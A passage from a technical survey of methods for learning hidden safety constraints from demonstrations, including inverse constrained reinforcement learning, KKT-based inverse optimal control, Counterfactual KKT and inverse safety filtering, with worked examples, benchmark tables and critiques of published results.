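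They want a hard constraint, but a sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so every trajectory has some cost and a budget of exactly zero would rule out every policy. They write that they set the budget, α, to a very small value, but their list of settings gives 0.0 for every task. With a true zero, the penalty weight would keep rising for as long as training lasted. In either case, the policy is trained on a soft version of the hard constraint.

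The same list also sets 1/β, the weight on entropy, to 0.0, which assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator. A policy trained this way would always take A at first and, once A was excluded, always take B. It would then match the courier exactly, and nothing would lower C's score. (PPO policies keep some randomness during training, so a few trips might still use C.) This setting protects the ring road better than the regulariser does, but it doesn't allow for a demonstrator who sometimes chooses badly. If a second courier were free to use the yard and did so on 87 per cent of trips, occasionally making a poor choice, a policy that always takes A would use the yard more often than the courier. The learner would then start to lower A's score, even though that route is allowed.

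**Reusing old trajectories.** Training a policy is the slow part, so the learner performs up to ten constraint updates before it trains a new one. After the first of these updates, the recorded trajectories come from a policy trained on an earlier constraint. The learner corrects for this with *importance weights*, which make a recorded step count for more or less than one step:

ω(s, a) = ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a)

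After the first update on the three routes, each recorded trip along A counts as 0.79 of a trip and each trip along B as 1.22. The correction is approximate because the derivation assumes that the normalising sum Z hardly changes between updates.

**Early stopping.** Importance weights become unreliable when the old and new policies differ too much. Anwar and colleagues therefore calculate upper bounds on the KL divergence between the policies in both directions, and end the round if either bound exceeds a set value. The bound in one direction is valid. The other, as published, is twice the logarithm of the average weight, which is negative whenever the average weight is below 1. For the courier's first update it is −0.35, although a KL divergence can't be negative. Early stopping must therefore depend mostly on the valid bound. In experiments on a simulated robot, the researchers switched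 off the importance weights, early stopping or both, and varied the number of updates per round. They concluded that the method needs both importance weights and early stopping.

### Results on simulated robots

Anwar and colleagues tested ICRL on three tasks and compared it with two simpler ways to train ζ. The first trains a *binary classifier* to distinguish the demonstrator's trajectories from those of an agent trained without the constraint. The second adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL doesn't normally use a known reward, so the researchers used the discriminator as ζ and trained the policy on the reward r(s, a) + log ζ(s, a), which heavily penalises steps with a score near zero.

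The first task, LapGridWorld, is about reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The agent is supposed to drive clockwise round a track and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. An agent trained on reward alone steps back and forth over one of these tiles and earns more than the demonstrator, who drives round the track. The missing rule is in effect "don't turn back", and the learner had to infer it from a single demonstration of 200 steps.

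The other two tasks use the simulated robots HalfCheetah, which has 18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, and Ant, which has four legs, 113 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions. Both earn reward for the distance they cover and move backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint forbids every position more than 3 units behind the origin. The learner had 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 45 of 500 steps for Ant.

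Anwar and colleagues report the results as training curves, averaged over five random seeds for LapGridWorld and ten for the robots. ICRL and the GAIL variant both reached the demonstrator's level on all three tasks, while the binary classifier did much worse. The results show that the gradient method works with a high-dimensional state, but the robots' constraint is a single straight boundary that depends on only one of the state's many numbers.

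The transfer experiment also used constraints learned on Ant. ICRL's constraint worked on a disabled Ant and a point-like robot, but the GAIL variant's did not. Because the point robot has no legs, the researchers retrained ζ for the transfer to that robot using only the Ant's position. They therefore had to decide in advance which part of the state the constraint could depend on.

The binary classifier failed in the same way as the GAIL variant. Its agents had no violations, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored constraints. The test environment ends a run at the first violation, so the unconstrained agent had little time to earn anything, and earning even less is a very poor result. An agent can avoid violations by doing nothing, so a low violation rate is good evidence for a learned constraint only if the agent also earns a reasonable reward.

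### A common benchmark

Researchers had been testing their methods on their own tasks and demonstrations, which made results hard to compare. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a shared set of tests in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Five use simulated robots with a limit on their position along one axis. HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker may not go more than 3 units backwards, and Swimmer may not go more than 0.5 units forwards. The fifth, a pendulum on a cart, earns more reward on the left but may not go far in that direction.

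Two further tests use HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. The researchers divided the recordings into 3,041 scenarios, each under 1,000 time steps long. In each run, the agent takes over one car while the others follow their recorded paths. The hidden constraint is either a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other vehicles.

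Liu and colleagues generated the demonstrations by training an agent that knew the constraint and keeping only its runs without a violation. They didn't use demonstrations from the human drivers because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers were following. The tests therefore measure whether a method can recover, in realistic traffic, a rule that the researchers wrote, but not whether it would recover the unwritten rules of driving.

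The benchmark has two measures. The *violation rate* is the share of runs in which the trained policy breaks the true constraint at least once. *Feasible reward* is the reward the policy collects before its first violation. The researchers compared their own new variational method with ICRL and both of Anwar and colleagues' baselines. The table gives the violation rate followed by the feasible reward, averaged over 100 runs.

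| Task | ICRL | GAIL variant | Binary classifier | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,480 | 47%; 870 | 0%; 3,810 |
| Ant | 0%; 8,550 | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 12,000 | 2%; 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 73%; 1.02 | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.73 | 39%; 6.64 |
| Walker | 19%; 127 | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | 88%; 64 | 42%; 578 | 84%; 141 | 59%; 191 |
| Motorway, speed | 31%; 0.97 | 14%; −19.3 | 33%; −0.29 | 24%; −0.90 |
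| Motorway, distance | 41%; 2.15 | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.84 | 31%; 4.60 |

The variational method differs from ICRL in how it represents the constraint. For each state-action pair, its network outputs the two parameters of a beta distribution, which describes how likely each score between 0 and 1 is. A pair that the data say little about can have a wide distribution, where ICRL would give it a single number. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus the KL divergence from a prior distribution. The policy then has to satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, which makes it more cautious where the constraint is uncertain. The method had a lower violation rate than ICRL on every task except Ant, though ICRL earned more on Walker. (A related line of work lets the user demand a particular level of confidence in the constraint.)

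ICRL's results are much weaker in the benchmark than in the original experiments. On HalfCheetah, where the boundary is the same in both, its policy broke the constraint in 40 per cent of the benchmark's runs. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Anwar and colleagues counted violations per time step, so a run with one bad step in a thousand scores 0.001, whereas the benchmark counts the whole run as a violation. The benchmark's measure is more relevant for a constraint that is supposed to be hard.

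The ranking of the methods isn't stable either. The binary classifier, which did poorly in the original study, got more reward than ICRL on Ant, and neither method had any violations there. On the motorway, the GAIL variant had the lowest violation rates, but its rewards of −19.3 and −17.0 were far below the other methods'. This repeats the pattern from the transfer experiment. Liu and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats the others. On the motorway, all four fell well short of an agent trained with the true constraint.

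The researchers also added random noise to the robots' movements, and the methods kept working until the noise became large. A moderate amount reduced violations for ICRL and the binary classifier, because it led them to learn stricter constraints. Stricter constraints are an improvement only if the additional behavior they rule out is really forbidden, which the violation rate doesn't measure. When the researchers imposed the speed and distance limits together, the violation rates stayed about the same but the rewards fell considerably. ICRL was the most robust of the four methods when some demonstrations broke the constraint.

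### Learning from recordings alone

The loop takes a lot of computation. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ICRL as an optimisation problem with three interdependent levels, and compares it with the simpler approach of correcting the reward. Each round also runs a partly trained policy in the environment. A policy that drives through the yard does no damage in a simulator, but some systems have no good simulator. Anwar and colleagues give industrial plant controllers as an example, and suggest learning constraints from logged data alone.

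In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) take up that suggestion with a method called ICSDICE. It works *offline*, learning from a fixed set of recordings without running a policy during training. According to Zhang and colleagues, its inputs are a set of demonstrations that respect the constraint and a set of recordings from policies that may break it.

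The method looks for *superior distributions*, which are patterns of behaviour that would earn more than the demonstrator. It constructs them from recordings by estimating how much more or less weight each recorded step should get. As in Chou and colleagues' 2018 work, such behaviour counts as unsafe, so the steps that make it superior are likely to be forbidden. In the courier's case, the second set might hold trips by drivers who ignore the rule about the yard. Giving more weight to their trips along A produces an imaginary courier who is faster than the real one, and the yard is where the two differ. The ring road does not help create a superior distribution, because including it would not make any mixture of trips faster than B.

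Chou and colleagues' learner uses a model of the dynamics to generate the better trajectories, whereas ICSDICE has to find them in the recordings. If nobody ever drove through the yard, ICSDICE can't construct the faster courier's route from the recordings. Zhang and colleagues object that recording such trips on a real system may be as dangerous as the online exploration that the method is meant to avoid.

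Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovers constraints more accurately than the methods they compared it with, and that it scales to high-dimensional environments. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results for ICSDICE are less encouraging, though they were testing it as a baseline for their own method. In four simulated mazes, they divided the area shared by the predicted and true forbidden areas by the total area the two cover, so a perfect map scores 1. ICSDICE averaged 0.425, compared with 0.379 for an adapted imitation method. A planner using ICSDICE's maps reached the goal from at least 17 of 20 starting points on average, but spent 14 to 21 per cent of its time steps in forbidden areas. With the true map, the same planner spent at most 6 per cent there.

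Zhang and colleagues also ran ICSDICE on five robot tasks, using 50,000 recorded steps from the demonstrator and 200,000 from other policies. The resulting policies broke the constraint on an average of 82 to 170 steps per 1,000, depending on the task. Results varied widely between random seeds. On one version of Ant, the average was 87.5 steps with a standard deviation of 117.

In a simpler test, ICSDICE was given the form of the constraint, a straight boundary, and had to infer only its position. The true boundary was at −3.0 for both robots. ICSDICE placed it at −1.23 for HalfCheetah, which would forbid a good deal of permitted ground, and at −3.99 for Ant, which would permit a strip of forbidden ground. The method can therefore produce both spurious and missed constraints even when the form of the constraint is known.

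### Learning safe behaviour without an explicit constraint

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) removes a different part of the loop, the step that solves a separate constrained problem. Its method, SafeQIL, learns a policy directly but still trains in a simulator.

They object to scoring whole trajectories for two reasons. First, multiplying the scores is too strict, since a single unfamiliar step can give the whole trajectory a low score however well the agent recovers afterwards. Second, a large reward can outweigh a doubtful score. In the three-route example, if ζ is 0.5 for the yard and 1 for the other two routes, the maximum-entropy policy still takes the yard on 76 per cent of trips.

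SafeQIL works instead with *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The method changes how the agent learns these values in three ways:

- A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s belongs with those the demonstrator visited. In familiar states the agent receives mostly the task reward, and in unfamiliar ones mostly a penalty of log φ(s).
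- For an unfamiliar state, the learner looks up a similar state in the demonstrations. If the agent's Q-value is higher than that of the demonstrated action, training pushes it down.
- The learner also updates Q-values directly on the demonstrations, so that demonstrated actions keep realistic values.

An action that leads from an unfamiliar state back to a familiar one can still have a high Q-value, so the agent has an incentive to recover after a mistake.

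This design no longer distinguishes unfamiliar states from forbidden ones. The courier visited neither the yard nor the ring road, so the discriminator would learn low scores for both. ICRL's first update treats the two very differently, because the policy had a strong reason to use one and hardly any reason to use the other. SafeQIL also produces no constraint set that a person could check or a safety filter could enforce.

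Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the method on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated environments that count each contact with a hazard as a cost. For each task, a person used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations, none of which incurred any cost. The table gives the average cost, then the average reward, over three random seeds. The researchers ran ICRL with two groups of settings, and the table uses whichever had the lower cost.

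| Task | SafeQIL | ICRL | Variational method | GAIL | No constraint | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 34.2; 5.3 | 42.8; −0.5 | 63.0; 21.9 | 44.8; 7.2 | 49.2; 27.5 | 0; 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 29.3; 27.1 | 34.1; 8.2 | 5.5; 26.3 | 34.0; 11.9 | 392.2; 58.8 | 0; 24.3 |
| Press buttons with a car | 70.1; −3.8 | 145.9; −15.8 | 34.7; −14.1 | 98.2; 0.1 | 299.3; 19.5 | 0; 14.1 |
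| Push an object with a car | 57.2; −0.6 | 178.8; 1.2 | 55.8; −9.1 | 88.0; 0.8 | 245.4; 1.5 | 0; 7.5 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than ICRL on all four tasks, but its results against the variational method were mixed. The variational method was clearly better at circling, with less than a fifth of the cost for almost the same reward. It also had a lower cost on both car tasks, although its rewards there were much worse. On the button task, SafeQIL earned a reward of −3.8 where the person earned 14.1, so its policy wasn't really doing the task, although the researchers present it as the best compromise. Its cost there had a standard deviation of 73, which is larger than the average. No method came close to the person, who completed every task without touching a hazard.

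The researchers also removed parts of SafeQIL one at a time on the goal-reaching task. Without the penalty for unfamiliar states, the cost rose from 34 to 45. Without the limit on Q-values, the average cost fell to 29, but its standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 14. They draw the modest conclusion, based on three seeds, that the limit makes the results more consistent.

When they repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, nearly every method tended to get worse, including ICRL and the variational method. This was their most surprising result, because in the maximum-likelihood account more demonstrations should help by ruling out false bans. With eight times the data, SafeQIL's pessimistic cost (the average plus one standard deviation) on the goal-reaching task was slightly above that of the agent with no constraint.

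Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the person's habits changed between recording sessions. The larger sets would then contain different responses to almost the same situation, and a learner that assumes one consistent demonstrator would struggle to fit them. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by comparing 320 demonstrations from one session with 320 from several.

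## Inferring constraints from the optimality conditions of control

A maximum-entropy learner has to list or simulate what else the demonstrator might have done. Control engineers can often avoid this by using the fact that no small permitted change can improve an optimal trajectory. If a small change would improve such a trajectory, a constraint must rule that change out, and the learner can calculate where the constraint lies.

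This approach is called *constrained inverse optimal control*. In this field, "cost" means what the demonstrator tries to minimise, usually the negative of the reward, and not the penalty for breaking a constraint. Many researchers assume the constraints are known and infer the cost. For example, *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) recovers the weights of a cost function from noisy demonstrations of a system with known dynamics. Inferring a constraint uses the same equations with different unknowns.

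### The conditions and a worked case

Suppose the demonstrator chooses a trajectory ξ to minimise a cost c(ξ). The trajectory must obey known equations h(ξ) = 0, such as the laws of motion, and a hidden constraint g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0. The learner knows the form of g but not the parameter θ, which might be the position of a wall. Apart from some degenerate cases, every local optimum satisfies the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*:

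1. Feasibility: h(ξ) = 0 and g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0. The trajectory breaks no constraint.
2. Non-negative multipliers: λ ≥ 0. The multiplier λ measures how hard the constraint pushes back, and it can push in only one direction.
3. Complementary slackness: λ · g(ξ, θ) = 0. The constraint pushes only where the trajectory touches it.
4. Stationarity: ∇c(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ, θ) + ν∇h(ξ) = 0. The pull towards lower cost and the push from the constraints cancel out.

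Here ∇ is the gradient, and ν, which can have either sign, is the multiplier for the known equations. A planner solves for ξ given θ, while the learner uses the recorded ξ to solve for θ and the multipliers.

A demonstrator moves along a line, and stopping at x has a cost of (x − 5)². The cost is lowest at 5, but the demonstrator stops at 3. If the constraint has the form x ≤ θ, then g = x − θ and its gradient is 1. The gradient of the cost at 3 is 2 · (3 − 5) = −4, so stationarity requires −4 + λ = 0, which gives λ = 4. Because λ isn't zero, complementary slackness requires 3 − θ = 0, so the limit θ is 3.

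The multiplier also gives the rate at which the demonstrator's objective would fall if the limit were relaxed. Moving the limit from 3 to 3.1 would lower the objective by 0.39, close to the multiplier, 4, times the change of 0.1.

If the demonstrator had stopped at 5, the gradient of the cost would be zero and so would λ. Slackness would then hold for any θ, and feasibility would require only that θ be at least 5. The learner would know that 5 is allowed, but not whether 6 is. If the demonstrator had stopped at 6, λ would have to be −2, which violates the second condition. No upper limit can explain an overshoot, so the learner would have to doubt the cost function or the assumed form of the constraint.

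One recording is enough to determine θ, but any error in the recording or the cost directly affects the inferred value. If a cautious demonstrator stops at 2.8, the inferred limit is 2.8. If the demonstrator's real target was 3, nothing is forbidden and the inferred limit is spurious.

The KKT conditions also test a trajectory only against small changes to it. The courier's route B can be locally optimal whether or not the yard on route A is open, because no small change to B turns it into A. A KKT learner would infer that the yard is closed only if the street ran along the yard's edge and the van drove right beside the fence.

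### Solving for the shape of the constraint

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, write out the conditions for every demonstration and look for one θ that satisfies them all. They typically describe the forbidden region as a union of boxes, with θ giving the positions of the faces. A state is outside a box if it lies beyond at least one face. Slackness similarly requires either the multiplier or the distance to the face to be zero. Variables restricted to 0 and 1 can represent these either-or conditions, which turns the search into a *mixed-integer linear program* that standard software can solve. If no single box can explain the demonstrations, the learner adds another and tries again.

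Several values of θ may fit. To test whether a state is forbidden, the learner assumes that it's allowed and checks whether any θ still fits. If none does, the state must be forbidden. The opposite test identifies states that must be allowed, and the rest remain uncertain. In the worked example, a stop at 3 shows that 4 is forbidden, while a stop at 5 leaves 6 uncertain. Chou and colleagues prove that the certain answers are correct if the assumed form of the constraint is exact and every demonstration is locally optimal. For imperfect demonstrations, their learner minimises violations of stationarity and slackness instead of requiring them to be zero, and the proof no longer applies.

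They also prove that, given unlimited demonstrations and a complete set of lower-cost, forbidden trajectories, assuming local optimality can never reveal more forbidden states than assuming global optimality. In one example, two paths bend round a rectangular obstacle. A line of zero thickness, touching each path at its bend, would explain both, so the local method can't show that any area is forbidden. A method that assumes global optimality can use the lower-cost paths through the obstacle as further evidence.

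In practice, it's hard to generate enough of those lower-cost paths, and the local method did better in the larger tests. In one, which simulated a robot bartender with seven joints, the learner had to find 15 parameters describing the bar, the cabinet, how far the drink could tilt and how much space to leave around the customer. From five imperfect human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, it recovered the allowed and forbidden regions in full and solved for the parameters in 17 seconds. The researchers' earlier method, which samples lower-cost trajectories, failed to learn that the bar top and the cabinet were off limits. In the other test, the learner had to find 23 parameters for a quadrotor from six computer-generated flights.

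The quadrotor learner was given only a range for each weight in the cost function. In a smaller example, the learner recovered the whole constraint even with 20 unknown weights, all of which penalised long paths. But it recovered nothing when there were only two unknown weights that could also be negative, because a demonstrator who wants a long path would take the same detours without an obstacle.

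*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) assumes more about the system, which makes the calculation simpler. The method requires known linear dynamics, a known quadratic cost, and constraints with straight boundaries. If the learner also knows how many boundaries there are and when the demonstrator touched each one, it can recover them by solving linear equations. In two dimensions, two different contact points on a boundary are enough to determine it.

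The contact times are usually unknown. In that case, Papadimitriou and Li minimise the sum of the squared violations of stationarity and slackness in alternating steps. Finding the best multipliers for a fixed boundary is a least-squares problem, and so is finding the best boundary for fixed multipliers. The procedure converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution, so running it from several random starts can help. An outer loop adds boundaries one at a time until another boundary barely reduces the sum. In the tests, the researchers judged when to stop by looking at the curve of this sum, without setting a threshold.

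They report good estimates from one to ten demonstrations in a two-dimensional task and on a simulated robot arm, even when the arm didn't quite follow its optimal path. They chose starting positions that would bring the demonstrator into contact with the boundaries. Their method identified much more of the allowed region than the 2020 method did, with a similar rate of dangerous errors. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the older method's results included only what could be established for certain from ten query points, while theirs were a best guess.

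Both methods need equations for the dynamics. Recent work still uses the optimality conditions. One example is *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), which is also about choosing new demonstrations.

### Learning the dynamics from the same demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues replace the dynamics equations with a neural network f̂, trained on the demonstrator's recorded steps, that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

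When the form of the constraint is known, they substitute f̂ into the KKT conditions and solve for θ much as in the 2020 method. From one recorded trajectory per task, they estimated HalfCheetah's boundary at −2.98 (true value −3) and the squared radius of an obstacle for a simulated swimmer at 0.048 (true value 0.04).

For the four-legged Ant, the estimate was −2.05 instead of −3, which forbids almost a full unit of permitted ground. The program strictly requires the demonstrations to be feasible, so the learner could return −2.05 only if the recorded robot never went further back than that. The learner probably used the boundary to explain imperfections in the robot's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues do report that the Ant demonstrations satisfied the optimality conditions less well.

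Their main method, Counterfactual KKT, is for constraints of unknown form. A second network, ĉ, gives each state and action a score, with positive scores meaning "forbidden". For one recorded step from x to x′ with action u, the method forms the expression

L = −r(x, u) + λ · ĉ(x, u) + ν · (f̂(x, u) − x′)

and trains ĉ to reduce the average over the demonstrations of

‖∇L‖² + 10 · max(ĉ, 0)² + 0.01 · (λĉ)² + 0.1 · |ĉ|

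The first three terms penalise violations of stationarity, feasibility and slackness. The last term keeps the network from giving every demonstrated step a very negative score. The learner sets λ to 100 · σ(ĉ), where σ is the sigmoid, instead of solving for it. In the worked case, a score of zero at x = 3 gives a λ of 50, so the network needs a slope of 0.08 there to balance the pull of 4.

Treating each step separately loses part of the original conditions. A driver who brakes early for a bend gives up speed now for a benefit several seconds later. The full KKT conditions account for this through a chain of ν values that link each step to the next. In the per-step version, each ν can take any value within a fixed range, and neighbouring values need not be consistent. Zhang and colleagues tried the full version, but the loss became infinite or undefined on two robot tasks, and the policies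 received very little reward on the others.

### Imagined violations

Demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour, so this loss says little about states the demonstrator never visited. Counterfactual KKT fills the gap with imagined behaviour:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to the actions 64 times, and use f̂ to predict where each altered sequence would lead.
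3. Add up the predicted reward, including an estimate of what the demonstrator would still earn from the final state.
4. Do the same for the demonstrator's own actions, and keep the altered sequences that score higher.
5. Train ĉ to give each of these sequences an average score above a positive margin.

The estimate of future reward in step 3 keeps a sequence from scoring well just because it gains speed on the way into a dead end. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstration is globally optimal and the predictions and the estimate are exact, any sequence that scores higher than the demonstration must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise the demonstrator could have done better by switching to it. For the courier, an altered trip that cuts through the yard could score higher, but one that heads for the ring road shouldn't.

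In the four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. All the methods had to mark the highest-scoring 15 per cent of the maze as forbidden, so the overlap measures how well they located the forbidden areas, not how well they estimated their total size. A planner using the new maps spent 4 to 9 per cent of its time in forbidden areas, on average less than half as much as with ICSDICE's maps.

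The next table gives the average number of violations per 1,000 steps on five robot tasks. The last two columns show how much of the behaviour recorded from other policies is allowed by the true constraint and by the learned one.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Truly allowed | Allowed by learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
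| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

Counterfactual KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task and earned more reward on Hopper and on the Ant with limited joint speeds. But a stricter constraint can also reduce violations, as it did in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the scores separate forbidden from permitted states, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Ant with limited joint speeds scored 0.62 and Hopper 0.60, so much of the improvement in safety on these tasks may come from forbidding many states. HalfCheetah scored 0.99, but its policy still broke the limit on 54 steps in 1,000. Since the ranking was that good and the cut-off was strict, most of those violations probably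 come from how the policy was trained.

That training used the other policies' recordings, minus the steps that the learned constraint rejected. The constraint learner saw only safe data, but the robot results don't show that the whole process can work without unsafe recordings. The maze planner is better evidence that it can.

The researchers also trained the network with each half of the method alone. Imagined violations alone ranked states well (0.78 on average) but produced a constraint that rejected every recorded step. The KKT conditions alone averaged 0.56 and usually produced a constraint that allowed too much. In this method, the KKT conditions seem to help mainly by setting the constraint's threshold, while the network seems to learn to tell forbidden states from permitted ones mostly from the imagined violations.

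### When the learned dynamics are wrong

The imagined sequences can stray far from the demonstrations, where f̂ is least reliable. On the robot tasks, the added noise has a standard deviation of 2, although actions range only from −1 to 1. If f̂ wrongly predicts that a van can cross a muddy field at full speed, the imagined trip will beat the real one and the learner will mark the field as forbidden. If it wrongly predicts that the yard is slow, driving through the yard will show no gain and the learner may miss the constraint. The estimate of future reward is also less reliable far from the demonstrations, because it too comes only from the demonstrator's trips.

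Zhang and colleagues offer a sensitivity analysis for the version with a constraint of known form. If z is the full solution, including θ and the multipliers, and ψ the weights of f̂, then near the fitted weights ψ̂

‖z(ψ) − z(ψ̂)‖ ≤ K · ‖ψ − ψ̂‖ + higher-order terms

where K depends on the equations at the fitted solution. A small change in the dynamics model therefore causes a roughly proportional change in the inferred constraint. The result requires every constraint to be clearly active or clearly inactive. It would fail for a demonstrator who stops at 5 when the limit is also 5, because the multiplier and the distance to the limit are then both zero.

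The bound offers little reassurance about places far from the data, because it covers only small changes to the weights and the true dynamics may be far from the fitted model. It doesn't cover the imagined violations. It also assumes a very smooth network, but the experiments use ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks.

Better evidence comes from a direct check against the true constraints, in which 92 to 100 per cent of the imagined sequences that the learner kept contained at least one forbidden state. However, training raises the average score of the whole sequence, and on Hopper a quarter of the states in those sequences were permitted. The check also used the states that f̂ predicted, not those the robot would have reached, so it shows that most of the labels were right but not that the predictions were. It also can't reveal forbidden areas that the imagined sequences never entered.

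### Reading a constraint from a safety filter

All these methods depend on knowing what the demonstrator wants. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where part of that is known exactly. The demonstrator is a robot with a safety filter, which replaces a planned action u_plan with the nearest action that satisfies a safety condition. The filter's cost is ½‖u − u_plan‖², whatever the robot's task is.

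The condition uses a *control barrier function* h, which is non-negative in safe states. At each step the filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(present state)

with γ between 0 and 1. The robot may approach an obstacle, but h can lose at most a fraction γ of its value per step. When the filter changes an action, stationarity gives

u_safe − u_plan = λ∇h

where the gradient is with respect to the action. For a round obstacle and a robot that can accelerate equally well in every direction, the correction points directly away from the obstacle's centre. An observer who knows the obstacle's radius can then find its distance from the safety condition, which holds with equality.

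Suppose a robot at position 0 plans to move to 2, but its filter lets it go only to 1. The obstacle has a radius of 1 and its centre is at θ. If γ is 0.5, then (θ − 1)² − 1 must equal half of θ² − 1. The only solution that puts the robot outside the obstacle is θ = 3.73. The obstacle's near edge is then at 2.73, so the observer has located it while the robot is still well clear of it.

Nguyen and colleagues show that θ can be recovered locally from one observation if the filter is actively changing the action, the robot has enough independent controls, and the barrier's gradient depends strongly enough on θ. For barriers like the one in the example, the recovered θ is also unique.

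The calculation is harder when two robots carry something together and the filter must also keep them a set distance apart, because there is then one more unknown than there are equations. The researchers look for an approximate solution close to an initial guess using Newton's method, which solves a series of linear approximations. They prove that the iterations converge to a stationary point of the penalised problem if the penalty for moving away from the guess is large enough. They describe this as convergence to the true constraint, which the theorem does not establish.

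In 100 simulated runs with two robots and two or three obstacles, the method found 90 per cent of the obstacles and inferred none that didn't exist. An alternative that searched for obstacle positions that would reproduce the filtered action found 80 per cent, but also inferred an average of 7.4 nonexistent obstacles per run. When the filter only forbade entering the obstacle, without the gradual barrier condition, the first method's discovery rate fell to 19 per cent. The demonstrating robot then often reacted only after its partner had hit something.

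The researchers also tested the method on two Unitree Go2 four-legged robots joined by a rope. The rear robot knew where the obstacles were, and the front one had to infer them from the rear one's actions. The pair went around a circular object in one test and through a gap between two walls in the other. These tests show that the calculation is fast enough for real robots, but they relied on a motion-capture system to track the robots' positions and gave each robot direct access to the other's filtered action. A robot observing an unfamiliar agent would have to estimate that action and guess the planned one.

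### Choosing between optimality conditions and ICRL

The choice depends largely on what is available before the inference starts.

| Method | Dynamics | Form of the constraint | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues (2020) | Known equations | Boxes or another assumed form | A few demonstrations |
| Papadimitriou and Li | Known and linear | Straight boundaries | One to ten demonstrations |
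| Nguyen and colleagues | Known equations | Known shape, unknown position | Planned and filtered actions |
| Counterfactual KKT | Learned from demonstrations | Neural network | About 50,000 safe steps on the robot tasks |
| ICRL | Simulator | Neural network | Demonstrations and many simulated runs |

The 2020 method is attractive for a robot arm with known equations and obstacles that fit in boxes, because it needs few demonstrations and can be used to identify what remains uncertain. ICRL is better when there is a good simulator but nobody can guess the form of the constraint. It also suits choices between separate options, such as the courier's routes, where there is no gradient to balance. Counterfactual KKT suits cases with no equations or simulator but plenty of demonstrations.

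The method also needs a reward with a reliable gradient. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained only to predict its value, violations on HalfCheetah rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to also match the reward's gradient reduced them to 51, but that requires the true gradient.

Few studies compare the two families directly. Zhang and colleagues did so on HalfCheetah, using only the KKT part of their method. The KKT part had fewer violations and more reward than ICRL and the binary classifier, and did about as well as the GAIL variant, without the extra simulated runs that the others needed. However, HalfCheetah is the only one of their five robot tasks where the KKT conditions alone separated forbidden from permitted states well. On the other four, the conditions did little better than guessing, or worse.

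## Which constraints the demonstrations can identify

Even if the learner has exactly the right reward and dynamics, and the demonstrator is optimal and never breaks a rule, the learner can't always tell what is forbidden. An optimal courier would make the same ten trips along route B whether the rule covered only the yard or the ring road as well. A constraint is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely, so the rule about the ring road is not identifiable.

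### Why maximum likelihood forbids too much

Because a ban that no demonstration breaks never lowers the likelihood, a learner that is free to forbid anything maximizes the likelihood by forbidding everything that no demonstration contains. In the courier example, it would ban the ring road as well as the yard. If there were a fourth route that took 20 minutes, the learner would ban that too, even though the courier would almost never choose it and the ban would add less than a millionth of a nat per trip to the log-likelihood. More trips along B wouldn't remove any of these bans, because only a trip that goes somewhere new can rule one out.

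*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* explains why neural methods also tend to forbid too much. A policy trained with an entropy bonus has some chance of reaching every reachable state, so forbidding each state that the demonstrator didn't visit improves the constraint network's training objective. As in Anwar and colleagues' transfer experiment, the harm may appear only when the agent gets a new task.

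The same paper describes a method by Lindner and colleagues (2023) that is deliberately this cautious. It treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and allows a new agent only to mix the demonstrated trajectories. The method doesn't require the reward to be known, but its agent could perform very poorly on a new task.

### Limiting what the learner can forbid

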